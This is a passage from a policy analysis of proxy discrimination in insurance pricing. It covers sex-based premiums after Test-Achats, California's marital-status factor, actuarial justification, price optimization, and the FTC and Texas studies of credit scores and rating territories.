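The European Union banned sex-based premiums across a much larger market. An EU directive on equal treatment of men and women had included an exception that let member states permit them. On 1 March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The ruling meant a fundamental change for insurers in several countries, including Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to Clifford Chance's *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011). Insurers could not justify sex-based premiums even with reliable statistics, according to the New Law Journal's *Court rules gender-based insurance premiums are unlawful* (2011). The same article cites research for the Association of British Insurers, a trade body, which forecast that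 car insurance for young women could rise by 25%.

Whether premiums rise that much depends on what insurers use in place of sex. Suppose young men cost €600 a year to insure and young women €400, whatever their job. An insurer covers equal numbers of nurses, 90% of them women, and builders, 90% of them men. Before the ban, it charges by sex and ignores occupation, which doesn't affect cost. After the ban, it refits its model with occupation as the only factor.

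| Driver | Expected cost | Price before the ban | Price after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | €400 | €400 | €420 |
| Man, nurse | €600 | €600 | €420 |
| Woman, builder | €400 | €400 | €580 |
| Man, builder | €600 | €600 | €580 |

Men and women in the same job now pay the same price, as the ban requires. But builders now pay 1.38 times as much as nurses, whereas before the ban the job made no difference. Women pay €436 on average and men €564, so €128 of the original €200 gap remains. If the insurer ignored occupation too, everyone would pay €500 and women's premiums would rise by the forecast 25%. With occupation in the model, they rise by only 9% on average. The increase also varies among women, since a female builder pays €180 more than before and a female nurse only €20 more.

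Lawyers and actuaries foresaw this kind of substitution before the ban took effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that putting more weight on a driver's occupation or type of car could amount to indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact. It gave the example of charging builders a higher premium. It thought that using a direct stand-in for sex, such as shoe size, would also be unlawful.

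In slides for Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) contrasted two rating factors that insurers might have to justify. A high-performance engine was easy to justify, even if more men own such cars. Nursing was harder, and Grennan asked whether the job itself justified a lower premium or was a proxy for gender. As with the postal zones, an insurer cannot tell from claims by occupation alone. It would have to compare nurses with other women, which requires the data on sex that it could no longer use to set prices.

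These warnings describe what insurers could do and are not evidence that they did it. To find out, a researcher would need quotes for the same driver in different jobs, collected before and after December 2012. If prices for male-dominated jobs rose relative to those for female-dominated ones, that would suggest insurers were using occupation in place of sex. Comparing average prices for men and women would be much less informative, since men may also drive further or own more powerful cars.

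Grennan's slides also identify ways around the ban that do not involve the premium formula. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, could still charge by sex, so an insurer's costs could still depend on how many men and women it covered. In the example, an insurer that charged everyone €500 would gain €100 on each woman and lose €100 on each man, which gives it a reason to attract women. Irish law made it an offence to advertise "cheap insurance for ladies", but Grennan wondered whether insurers might turn to subtler techniques. The nineteenth-century life insurers had similarly used their agents to influence who bought their policies.

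### California and marital status

California banned the use of sex in setting auto insurance rates from 1 January 2019, as the California Department of Insurance announced in *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019). The state continued to allow marital status, an optional rating factor since 1996. According to NBC Palm Springs' *If You're Single, Auto Insurers Can Legally Charge You More* (2026), insurers typically charge single drivers 5% to 15% more and cite research in which unmarried drivers have more collisions and a higher risk of injury.

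A group of unmarried drivers sued, alleging that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married drivers because of the factor. They did not dispute that marital status has a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. The state had added marital status to the Unruh Civil Rights Act, its main civil rights statute for businesses, in 2005, and Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that governs auto rates, requires insurers to obey that Act. In *Ison v. Lara* (2026), the California Court of Appeal upheld the 1996 regulation by two votes to one. The Act confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and the majority counted the older, more specific regulation as such a law. The dissenting judge agreed that the commissioner may not approve rates that violate the Act, but argued that the 2005 amendment had changed the statutes on which the regulation rested, as Rosanes (2026) explains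 in *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California*.

Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara won the case, but two months later, on 16 September 2026, he proposed to end the use of marital status in auto rates. He argued that prices should depend on how people drive, not on circumstances that "have nothing to do with" their driving, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103 and founded the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, objects that marital status is a demographic trait and says voters wanted premiums based on things drivers control, such as their safety record and mileage. Kiplinger's *A California Court Just Upheld Higher Insurance Rates for Single Drivers* lists only Massachusetts and Hawaii as states that already bar the factor.

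The insurers have the stronger argument about prediction. Lara's claim that marriage has nothing to do with driving is hard to reconcile with a link to losses that even the plaintiffs accepted. Rosenfield's argument does not depend on denying that link. Insurers also charge widowed drivers more, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), and a spouse's death need not change how the survivor drives. If marriage predicts fewer claims mainly because careful people are more likely to marry, then marital status is a proxy for carefulness, and using it overstates the survivor's risk. The insurers' case is stronger if marriage itself makes people drive more cautiously. The undisputed statistics are compatible with either explanation.

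The department had announced no final rule by 13 November, according to its *2026 Press Releases*. If the rule takes effect, a married and an unmarried driver with otherwise identical records will pay the same. The remaining factors could still preserve some of the old price difference between married and unmarried drivers as groups. California requires insurers to use years of driving experience, and drivers with decades of experience are more likely to be married than new drivers. A model refitted without marital status would therefore tend to give experienced drivers a somewhat larger price advantage, which would benefit long-licensed single drivers and disadvantage newly licensed married ones.

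California limits such substitution more than most places do, because its insurers may use only the factors on an official list. An agent there could not add shopping records to a premium formula merely because they improved its predictions. But a permitted factor can still correlate with a prohibited one. InsuranceNewsNet's *Calif. Insurance Commissioner Sees 'Disturbing' Trends In Auto Insurance Discounts* reported department data showing that a quarter of Californians received discounts of 1.5% to 25.9% through "affinity groups", which include white-collar occupations. Fewer drivers received the discounts in areas with less education and larger communities of colour, although the state forbids rating factors based even partly on race.

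## Actuarial justification and what it lets through

Unlike California, most US states have no official list of rating factors. In those states, an insurer may use almost any variable that the law does not forbid, as long as it can connect the variable with expected cost. Regulators enforce this requirement through the rule that rates may not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory".

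### Where the three-part rule came from

The rule spread across the states at a time when insurers set prices together. In 1944 the US Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law applied to insurance. This threatened the bureaus through which insurers pooled claims data and agreed on rates. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran–Ferguson Act, which left insurance to the states so long as they regulated it. Regulators and the industry then drafted model laws that permitted joint rate-setting under supervision. *West Virginia Code Chapter 33 Article 20* still reflects this arrangement. Its opening sentence bars excessive, inadequate and unfairly discriminatory rates and authorises "cooperative action among insurers in rate making".

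Insurers might charge too much if they agree on prices, or too little to pay their claims if they are in a price war. West Virginia's workers' compensation law, *West Virginia Code §23-2C-18*, therefore treats a rate as inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses, even with investment income. Where there is no competition, it treats a rate as excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-run profit. The ban on unfair discrimination concerns price differences between customers. Vermont's statute, as Insurance Journal (2015) reported, treats these differences as unfair if they "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses".

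Schwarcz (2020), in *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, argues that the rule has outlived its purpose. Property and casualty insurers may no longer collude on rates, and he considers most of these markets extremely competitive. Regulators still spend many hours checking whether complicated pricing algorithms are actuarially justified.

They work mainly from the insurer's filing. Its core is a manual of base premiums, multipliers and rules from which anyone could calculate a customer's price. Supporting exhibits typically compare the multipliers indicated by the claims data with the ones the insurer selected. For a GLM, they may also include the coefficients and a measure of each one's precision. Much of the sorting can happen before these multipliers apply, because insurers often assign applicants to dozens or even hundreds of pricing tiers, as Schwarcz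 points out.

States differ in how early regulators see rate filings. Missouri accepts filings for several kinds of insurance up to ten days after the rates take effect, under the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *20 CSR 500-4.100 Rate Regulatory Law Interpretations*. New York has just adopted a stricter system for private cars that requires insurers to get approval before any rate increase, according to *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases* (Simpson, 2026).

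### Correlation without cause

Actuaries who prepare these filings also follow professional standards, which the Actuarial Standards Board sets in the United States. Its Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, *Risk Classification* (ASOP 12), covers rating factors. Under the version adopted in 2005, an actuary should select characteristics that are related to expected outcomes. The actuary demonstrates this relationship by showing that actual or reasonably anticipated experience correlates with the characteristic, and can use statistical analysis, clinical experience or expert opinion to do so. Rates are equitable if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost.

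The same version explicitly states that the actuary need not establish cause and effect. This makes practical sense. Insurers cannot assign people at random to drive old cars or live in wooden houses, so they can rarely prove what causes a claim. Even a driver's age is partly a stand-in for inexperience and risk-taking. Requiring proof of causation would rule out many useful factors that few people object to. But without any inquiry into cause, a correlation is enough to justify a proxy.

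### Why a proxy passes

In one version of the invented example with two postal zones, zone 1 costs the insurer more only because more members of the protected group live there. If the insurer has been charging everyone $450 and now wants to charge by zone, its filing could include the following evidence.

| | Current premium | Average claims | Claims as a share of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | $450 | $420 | 93% |
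| Zone 1 | $450 | $480 | 107% |

On these figures, customers in zone 0 pay too much and those in zone 1 pay too little. A multiplier of 480/420, or about 1.14, for zone 1 would correct both. The figures are accurate, and the difference will recur next year if the same people stay. But the whole $60 difference comes from the protected attribute. The table would be the same if busier streets had added $60 to everyone's costs in zone 1.

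Comparing the zones within each group would distinguish the two explanations. Here, members cost $500 in both zones and non-members $400 in both, so the zone predicts nothing once group membership is known. Schwarcz proposes a similar legal test, under which a factor is legitimate if it still predicts claims after controlling for prohibited characteristics. The long dispute over credit scores is largely about whether they would pass this test. Actuarial justification alone does not require such a comparison, and insurers often lack the data to make it, though some states have recently added duties to test outcomes.

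Bans on particular traits do little to fill the gap. According to Schwarcz, courts and regulators read these bans as stopping an insurer only from using the trait in its model or intentionally constructing a proxy for it. He cites *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2011), which held that under Texas law it does not matter whether a neutral practice has a disparate impact. An agent that adopted the postal zone because it raised a score would have done neither.

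### The case for charging by risk

Insurers have a serious argument for leaving the $60 in the price. *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing* (Klarkowski, 2025) sets out the position of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade body with more than 1,300 member insurers. NAMIC argues that one person's claims history is too short to establish their risk, so insurers have to rely on the average costs of groups. The more accurately insurers can estimate those costs, the more willing they are to cover high-risk customers, because they can charge enough to do so.

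The postal example supports this. If the insurer charges everyone $450, it loses $30 on each customer in zone 1 and gains $30 on each customer in zone 0. It would then have a reason to advertise only in zone 0, like the life insurers that stopped soliciting Black customers. The lower price would do little for zone 1 customers if no insurer would sell to them.

Klarkowski also points out that limits on risk-based pricing redistribute money according to risk rather than wealth, so low-income customers with low risks may end up subsidising richer customers with high risks. NAMIC adds that such subsidies can discourage safe driving. According to NAMIC's summary of a study by the actuarial firm Milliman, car insurance is more expensive on average in nearly every state that requires prior approval of rates. That comparison is weak evidence against prior approval, because states with expensive insurance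 may be more likely to adopt it.

The argument about incentives is much weaker for a proxy than for an ordinary rating factor. Someone who moves from zone 1 to zone 0 pays $60 less but has just as many accidents, so the surcharge doesn't encourage safer driving. Klarkowski also argues against charging everyone the same, but insurers could remove the weight a proxy gets from its correlation with a prohibited factor and still vary prices by driving record, mileage or anything else with an effect of its own.

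Klarkowski describes proxy discrimination as a concern about variables that correlate strongly with both risk and a protected class. Insurers are right to resist a rule against all such variables, but their position is harder to defend when a variable predicts cost only because it identifies members of that class. Insurers and their critics also disagree about what the law already covers. NAMIC lists income among the traits that statutes and ethical standards disallow, but Schwarcz notes that most states do not formally prohibit its use.

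### Ranking the factors and explaining them

California requires more than a correlation between a rating factor and claims. Under Proposition 103, a car insurance premium must depend, in decreasing order of importance, on the driver's safety record, miles driven each year and years of driving experience. The insurance commissioner may permit other factors by regulation if they have a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss". The regulations require each of these optional factors to carry less weight than years of experience, however well it predicts claims. If an optional factor would carry too much weight based on an insurer's data, the insurer must reduce that weight or increase the weight of the mandatory factors.

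This ranking limits how much an optional factor can add to the premium, including any part that comes from the factor's correlation with a protected attribute. But it also reduces the factor's own effect. The substantial relationship test is still statistical, and even the drivers who sued over marital status accepted that marital status met it. The ranking also doesn't make the mandatory factors neutral, since driving experience, for example, rises with age.

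Regulators elsewhere often ask informally for something closer to a causal explanation. At a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar, North Dakota's insurance commissioner, Jon Godfread, said that making complex models understandable was the hardest part of winning approval. Nibbelin writes in *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance* that a model will probably meet resistance, however accurate it is, if its results lack a "causation" that makes sense to regulators or the public. In its 2020 guidance on predictive models, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, similarly looks for a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible account of how a variable relates to losses that a layperson could follow. It does not require proof of causation.

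This helps exclude variables that nobody can explain, such as the last digit of a phone number. It is much less effective against proxies because they usually have a plausible explanation. For example, Zone 1 might have heavier traffic, builders might drive home tired, and people who shop at a men's clothing store might commute at rush hour. A language model can write an explanation like this for almost any variable, and could do so just as easily if the correlation were reversed.

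An insurer's explanation is more useful when someone checks it. If zone 1 costs more because of traffic, adding traffic counts to the model should remove most of the zone's effect. In the example it would not, because the zones differ only in who lives there. The regulator would then know that the explanation was wrong, though still not what the zone stood for.

### Searching through thousands of variables

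The correlations discussed so far are real, but any large set of claims also contains accidental ones, and actuaries use significance tests to screen them out. At the usual 5% level, a variable passes if a useless variable would show an equally strong link with cost by chance no more than one time in twenty. This works tolerably well when an actuary tests a dozen variables, each chosen for a reason. If an agent tests 2,000 useless variables, about 100 will pass. A regulator who sees only those 100 in a filing cannot tell that the agent discarded another 1,900.

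Holdout data, which the modeller sets aside before fitting, remove most of these flukes. If the agent tests the 100 survivors on these fresh records, about 5 will pass a second time. But if it tries all 2,000 variables against the holdout and keeps whatever scores well, it will again collect about 100 flukes. It then needs a third set of data that has played no part in the search.

Another remedy is to make the test stricter as the number of attempts grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 2,000 tests, each variable must pass at the 0.0025% level, and the chance of letting through any fluke is at most 5%. Less severe corrections limit the proportion of flukes among the variables kept. All of these corrections require an accurate count of everything the agent tried, including combinations and rescaled versions of the same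 column.

Neither remedy removes a true proxy. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 policies, half in each zone, and yearly claims have a standard deviation of $2,000 across customers. The holdout contains another 100,000 policies. The table compares the proxy zone with a factor that also divides customers in half but has a $40 effect of its own.

| Test | Flukes kept from 2,000 useless variables | Chance of keeping the $60 proxy | Chance of keeping the honest $40 factor |
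|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level | About 100 | Over 99% | 89% |
| 5% level, then again on a fresh holdout | About 5 | Over 99% | 78% |
| Bonferroni correction | Usually none | 70% | 15% |

The strictest test is the most likely to keep the proxy while rejecting the legitimate factor, because it measures how clearly a difference in cost stands out from random variation, and the proxy's difference is larger here. With a million policies, both factors would pass almost every time. More data therefore helps the insurer remove factors that matter only by chance, but it also makes the proxy more likely to stay in the model.

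A random holdout cannot expose the proxy because its customers live in the same two zones, in the same proportions. Records from another city might expose it if the protected group there were spread evenly across otherwise similar zones, because the $60 difference would then disappear. But an agent asked to predict claims in this city would have little reason to look for such a city.

### Price optimization

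Regulators have refused outright to let insurers use one kind of predictive variable, how much a customer will tolerate before leaving. Setting premiums partly by this tolerance is the form of price optimization they object to. Two households may be equally likely to claim, but one compares prices every year and the other has renewed without question for a decade. An insurer that can predict this difference earns more by charging the second household extra.

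Maryland was the first state to declare price optimization illegal, in October 2014, according to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026). The state's bulletin to insurers defined it broadly as varying premiums based on factors other than the risk of loss. The bulletin described one model that took into account whether a policyholder had complained. A complaint suggested that the customer would not accept an increase, so they could pay less than a customer with the same risk who had not complained. Ohio, California, New York and Florida followed by May 2015, and a year later Virginia became the nineteenth US jurisdiction to warn insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016).

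An NAIC task force, quoted in Consumer Reports (2020), had listed four practices it considered inconsistent with the ban on unfair discrimination: pricing by customers' sensitivity to price, by their tendency to shop around, by their tendency to ask questions or complain, and by adjustments to retain individual customers. Insurers may still charge for real differences in expenses. They may also have some room for judgement, since many rating plans allow discretionary credits within a filed range. Insurance Journal suggests that some of these credits probably go to customers whose brokers plead for them.

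These rulings show that the unfair discrimination standard can exclude a variable that would make an insurer money. But regulators rejected willingness to pay because it did not measure expected cost, so they could not use the same reasoning to reject a proxy for race or sex that does predict cost.

A model's prediction target matters as much as the columns it uses. A model that predicts claims might use years with the same insurer because long-standing customers have fewer accidents, which would lower their premiums. In a model that predicts who will tolerate a price increase, the same column would raise their premiums. An agent aiming to maximise profit would have a reason to find the second use, even if nobody mentioned price optimisation.

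The practice also complicates Schwarcz's proposal to abolish the three-part rule and rely on competition. He writes that some rating factors are valuable to insurers mainly for extracting profit from price-insensitive customers, and that this seems relatively common in some car and home insurance markets. The disparate impact lawsuits he would allow could stop such pricing where it harms a protected group, but they would not help loyal customers outside those groups.

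It is unclear how much price optimization still goes on. In October 2026 West Virginia's insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, warned that some insurers "may be using" it, in a bulletin with the same title as Maryland's from twelve years earlier (West Virginia Offices of the Insurance Commissioner, 2026). The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, replied that no US property and casualty insurer does so, and State Farm denied using it. *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reported that Hunter's office did not explain what had prompted the warning. The bulletin alone is therefore weak evidence that the practice has returned, but a denial on behalf of every insurer is also hard to verify. A Michigan bill introduced in June 2026 would ban the practice in car and home insurance (Civic Media, *Moss introduces bill to ban 'predatory' price optimization by insurance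 companies*, 2026).

### Missouri's proposal

In November 2026 Missouri proposed to require actuarial justification for all car insurance rates by 2028, and to ban surcharges on drivers after accidents that were not their fault (Romero, 2026, *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*). The proposed rule would define when a car insurance rate is unfairly discriminatory. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance estimates in its *Summaries of Proposed Rules* that the rule would cost private companies no more than $500 in total, which suggests that it expects insurers to have the necessary evidence already.

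Missouri's existing rule, the Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Section 20 CSR 500-2.600*, already treats some surcharges for not-at-fault accidents as unfair discrimination. Under the proposals, it would stop applying to policies issued or renewed from 1 January 2028. Not-at-fault accidents may well predict future claims, since a driver whom others hit often may spend more time in heavy traffic. If so, Missouri would be forbidding a surcharge that insurers could justify actuarially, because the state considers it wrong to charge people for other drivers' mistakes. For most other factors, evidence of a difference in cost would presumably be enough, and the insurer with two postal zones could supply it.

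## The disputes over credit scores and zip codes

Credit history and location would easily pass an actuarial test like the one Missouri has proposed, because they predict claims well. Critics often say they are proxies for race. This is hard to check when insurers have no data on race, but in the 2000s two government agencies matched insurance policies with official records of policyholders' race, and both sides still cite the results.

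### What an insurance score measures

A credit-based insurance score condenses a customer's credit report into one number. Insurers use it to predict how much a customer will claim, not whether they will pay the premium. It draws on much the same information as the scores lenders use to predict repayment: late payments, bankruptcies, debt relative to credit limits, recent applications for credit, and the age and type of accounts. Fair Isaac began selling the first modern insurance score, for home insurance, in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. By 2007 the fifteen largest US car insurers all used such scores, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study that Congress had ordered.

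To build a score, a developer takes old policies, looks up each customer's credit report from the start of the policy, and fits a model to the claims that followed. The model usually predicts the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Premiums already reflect a driver's age and record, so the score captures differences in claims that those factors miss. Race is not used to set premiums, so if claims still differ by race after accounting for the other factors, the score can pick up that difference too.

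Outsiders can rarely inspect the formula. Insurers keep it secret from competitors, and in states that require them to publish their models, most use a different model from the one they use elsewhere.

### How much of the score's effect comes from race

Five insurers with 27% of the car insurance market gave the Federal Trade Commission data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The data included a credit-based insurance score for the customer named first on each policy. The agency added customers' earlier claims, the median income of their neighbourhoods, and race data from the Social Security Administration. It then sorted customers into ten equal groups by score.

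The scores predicted claims well. Collision claims cost insurers $279 a year per car in the lowest-scoring tenth and $108 in the highest. Most of the difference came from how often people claimed. The average claim was about the same size at every score, except in comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, vandalism and hail. Even in the lowest tenth, there were only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, so the great majority of people made no collision claim in a given year.

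The scores also differed sharply by race. The lowest tenth of scores included 26% of African Americans and 19% of Hispanics, while the highest tenth included 3% and 5%. The median African American customer was at the 23rd percentile of all scores. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised this only to the 27th percentile.

To test whether the scores worked as a proxy, the agency first checked whether they predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, and they did. A score that only stood in for race would not predict claims among African Americans alone, just as the postal zone that is costlier only because of who lives there does not predict claims among members alone. Next, the agency checked whether claims differed by race, since a proxy for race could help predict claims only if they did. After allowing for other rating factors but not for credit, insurers paid 43%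 more in collision claims for African Americans than for non-Hispanic whites, and 33% more for Hispanics. For damage to other people's property, African Americans' claims were only 1% higher, so a score could gain almost no predictive power there by identifying African Americans.

Finally, the agency fitted each model twice, once with controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income and once without. The table shows the cost of the lowest-scoring tenth as a multiple of the cost of the highest-scoring tenth.

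| Type of cover | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to others' property | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Injury to others | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The figures in the right-hand column fell a little for three types of cover and rose slightly for the fourth. They would have fallen close to 1 if race had explained most of the scores' effect. The agency then used the scores' effects from the second set of models to calculate how they would change each group's predicted claims.

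| Group | Change when insurers add scores | Change with race and income controlled |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | −4.9% | −4.8% |

On these figures, about a ninth of the scores' effect on African Americans and a sixth of their effect on Hispanics came from acting as a proxy for race. The rest would remain even if an insurer removed the proxy effect entirely. That is why Leibowitz (2007), one of the five commissioners, could accept in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* that scores were not mainly a stand-in for race and still call the results "no cause for celebration".

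The Federal Trade Commission also tried to build a score that narrowed racial gaps and still predicted claims. Starting from 180 credit variables, it chose the fifteen that best predicted claims. When it repeated the search with controls for race, ethnicity and income, it selected thirteen of the same fifteen. It fitted a third version to white customers only, so that the model could not draw on racial differences. Both alternatives predicted claims about as well as the original, and both still gave African Americans and Hispanics much lower scores. The gap shrank only when the agency penalised variables for predicting race. The share of African Americans with scores in the lowest tenth then fell from 27% to 14%, but that model contained no variable directly measuring late payments and predicted claims far less well. The agency conceded that others might succeed where it had failed.

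### Reasons to doubt the small figure

Harbour voted against the study because insurers had chosen which data to hand over (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, 2007). The Federal Trade Commission could have compelled them to supply data under oath, as it had done with oil and drug companies. Instead it used a voluntary sample that it could not verify. The sample under-represented minorities and poor people, and it lacked actual premiums and some of the information insurers used to sort customers. Harbour thought the true proxy effect might be greater than the study found. The commission's majority (Federal Trade Commission, 2007) answered that the reliability of data matters more than how an agency obtains them, which is true but does not show that these data were reliable.

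The agency may also have underestimated how much of the scores' predictive power came from race. It inferred race for some customers from the people living on their Census block, and identified Hispanics partly by surname. When some race labels are wrong, controlling for race removes only part of its effect, and the rest is still attributed to the score. The agency probably made the opposite error for comprehensive cover, because it had no good measure of local car theft. The race variable may have captured some of the effect of living in areas with more car theft, which would make more of the scores' predictive power appear to come from race than actually did.

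Nobody has explained convincingly why credit scores predict claims. The Federal Trade Commission found too little evidence to choose between the available explanations. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies considered this a decisive objection to using the scores. They argued that without a demonstrated connection, insurers could use "any consumer characteristic, such as hair color". But the actuarial standards then in force required a factor to predict claims and nothing more, so insurers could have used hair color only if it predicted them.

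### What the Texas study could and could not test

Texas had gathered better data. For *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004), the Texas Department of Insurance obtained about 2 million car and home policies from six insurers, matched them with state records of individuals' race, and used surnames to identify Hispanics. Black policyholders' average scores were 10% to 35% worse than white policyholders', depending on the scoring model. At one car insurer, Black drivers made up 13% of drivers overall, 2% of those in the best range of scores and 33% of those in the worst.

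The state's insurance commissioner, Montemayor (2005), wrote that he had initially suspected that credit scores might add nothing to other rating factors and might merely be a surrogate for an unlawful one. Proof of that would have given him legal grounds for a ban. His department therefore modeled claims using credit scores along with territory, driver's age, driving record and several other factors. The worst-scoring tenth of policyholders still had claims 1.5 to 2 times those of the best-scoring tenth. Montemayor concluded that the scores were actuarially justified and that he could not ban them solely because of their disproportionate impact.

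This analysis could not settle his suspicion because the department's model did not include race. A perfect stand-in for race would also have added predictive power to territory, age and driving record. The method can expose a stand-in only when the data include the factor it stands in for. Birny Birnbaum, a former Texas regulator who directs the Center for Economic Justice, an advocacy group, gave an example at a hearing of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of US state legislators. According to the minutes, NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting* (2020), an insurer once asked Texas to approve a discount for homeowners who had stayed with the company, because claims fell relative to premiums with each year they stayed. But its figures combined homeowners with renters, who claimed more and left sooner. The insurer knew which customers rented,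 so the regulator could separate the two groups, and the pattern disappeared.

Colodny Fass' *U.S. House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations* reports that Federal Trade Commissioner Thomas Rosch defended his agency's conclusions at a congressional hearing in October 2007 by pointing to Texas. The Texas data support the conclusions that credit scores predict claims and differ by race. But they don't measure the proxy effect again, so the evidence for it still comes from the federal data that Harbour distrusted.

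### State limits and Washington's attempted ban

By June 2006, 48 states had regulated insurers' use of credit information in some way. Twenty-seven had followed a model law that NCOIL published in 2002, which permits credit scores but forbids insurers to raise a rate or refuse a customer on credit information alone. It also requires insurers to tell customers when their credit has counted against them, and to recalculate the price when someone corrects a credit report. A few states went further. The table shows their rules in 2006, as the Federal Trade Commission described them, along with Michigan's later law.

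| State | Limit on credit information |
|---|---|
| Hawaii | Banned by statute in car insurance |
| California, Massachusetts | Effectively banned in car insurance through state control of rates |
| Maryland | Banned in accepting or pricing existing customers |
| Oregon | No cancellation, refusal to renew or rate increase for existing customers |
| Michigan (2019) | Credit scores banned in car insurance, but insurance scores still allowed |

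New Jersey once had an effective ban and dropped it. According to The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account*, Michigan's law still lets insurers charge more for a low insurance score, which is not technically a credit score but comes from the same credit information.

A complete ban on credit scores would make other factors count for more. When the Federal Trade Commission added credit scores to its models, the surcharges for being a new customer and for buying little liability cover shrank considerably. A ban would reverse this, and those surcharges fall more heavily on Asian and Hispanic customers, who on average have been with their insurer for less time and buy lower limits. Insurers would also look for new variables. The agency cited an actuarial seminar presentation entitled *What to do When You Cannot Use Credit*. An AI agent searching for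 whatever improves prediction could find substitutes without such guidance.

Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, tried to ban credit scoring without a new law. A bill he backed in 2021 had stalled after passing one Senate committee, according to State of Reform (2021). On 23 March he issued an emergency rule temporarily banning the practice. In April a judge declined to halt the rule, finding that Kreidler had good cause and had not exceeded his authority, according to the Washington state Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021). The same judge struck the rule down in October.

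The insurers' trade groups said the October ruling came about because there was no emergency over credit history, according to Carrier Management (2021). They also said the rule had raised premiums for more than a million residents and hurt older people most. The claim about age is plausible because policyholders over 70 had the best average scores in the Texas data, and so had the most to lose. But the groups' figure doesn't show how many residents paid less under the rule.

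Kreidler called the decision narrow and promised further action, according to the Washington state Office of the Insurance Commissioner. In February 2022 he adopted another temporary ban. La Corte reported in *Washington Judge Overturns Insurance Rate Credit Scoring Ban* that the court paused the ban before it took effect and that a second judge, Indu Thomas, overturned it that July. Kreidler had relied on his power to prevent excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates. Thomas held that this general power could not override a specific state law allowing credit scoring. She nevertheless accepted that pricing by creditworthiness has a disparate impact on communities of colour, and that the rule protected people from it. Kreidler decided not to appeal, and a final order in August eliminated the rule, according to the Washington state Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022). Seventeen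 years earlier, Montemayor had similarly warned that a ban in Texas without legislation might spend years in court.

The argument has since moved towards home insurance, which the federal study did not cover. On 4 August 2026, Davidson (2026), in *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers’ use of credit scores*, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Ayanna Pressley and 18 other Democrats had questioned six insurers: Allstate, Farmers, Liberty Mutual, Progressive, State Farm and USAA. The legislators object that insurers have at times blamed rate increases on climate disasters alone, which hides the role of credit scores. They say seven states ban insurers from raising homeowners' rates because of credit history. Credit scores seem to predict home claims, and the Texas regulator found that they did. The Federal Trade Commission also summarises a study from 2000 in which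 home loss ratios were over 90% higher for customers with the worst credit characteristics than for those with the best, while the difference for car insurance was roughly 50%.

### Redlining and the drawing of territories

Redlining is the practice of denying loans or insurance to whole neighbourhoods, typically ones with many Black residents. Under territorial rating, an insurer sells policies everywhere but charges more in some places. Insurers can substitute one practice for the other. The Federal Trade Commission points out that insurers who cannot charge more in a costly area have a reason to refuse customers there or, if they must accept them, to avoid opening offices nearby.

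To draw rating territories, actuaries usually begin with small units such as zip codes and estimate each one's claims after allowing for the drivers and cars in it. Few zip codes have enough claims to trust alone, so actuaries blend each estimate with figures from the surrounding area:

blended cost = Z × own cost + (1 − Z) × cost of surrounding area

Z, the weight given to a zip code's own claims, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of policies. If a small zip code has recorded claims of $500 a car, the surrounding area averages $220 and Z is 0.1, the blended cost is $248 a car. The actuary then groups areas with similar blended costs into territories.

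An actuary who has no data on race cannot control for it at the first step, so any racial difference in claims stays in each zip code's estimate, like the $60 in the postal example. Grouping zip codes can make location a stronger proxy for race. Where people of different races live apart and their claims differ, the boundaries that best separate high costs from low will tend to follow the racial divide, although nobody drew them for that purpose.

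The Federal Trade Commission's study offers some evidence of the size of this effect. The agency built a measure of geographic risk from property damage claims. Adding it to the models raised African Americans' predicted claims by 5.4% and Hispanics' by 3.3%. When the models controlled for race, ethnicity and income, the increases were 4.7% and 2.2%. About an eighth of the measure's effect on African Americans and a third of its effect on Hispanics therefore came from location acting as a proxy for those characteristics. Both shares were larger than the corresponding shares for credit scores. No insurer used this measure, and the shares could be larger or smaller for finer territories.

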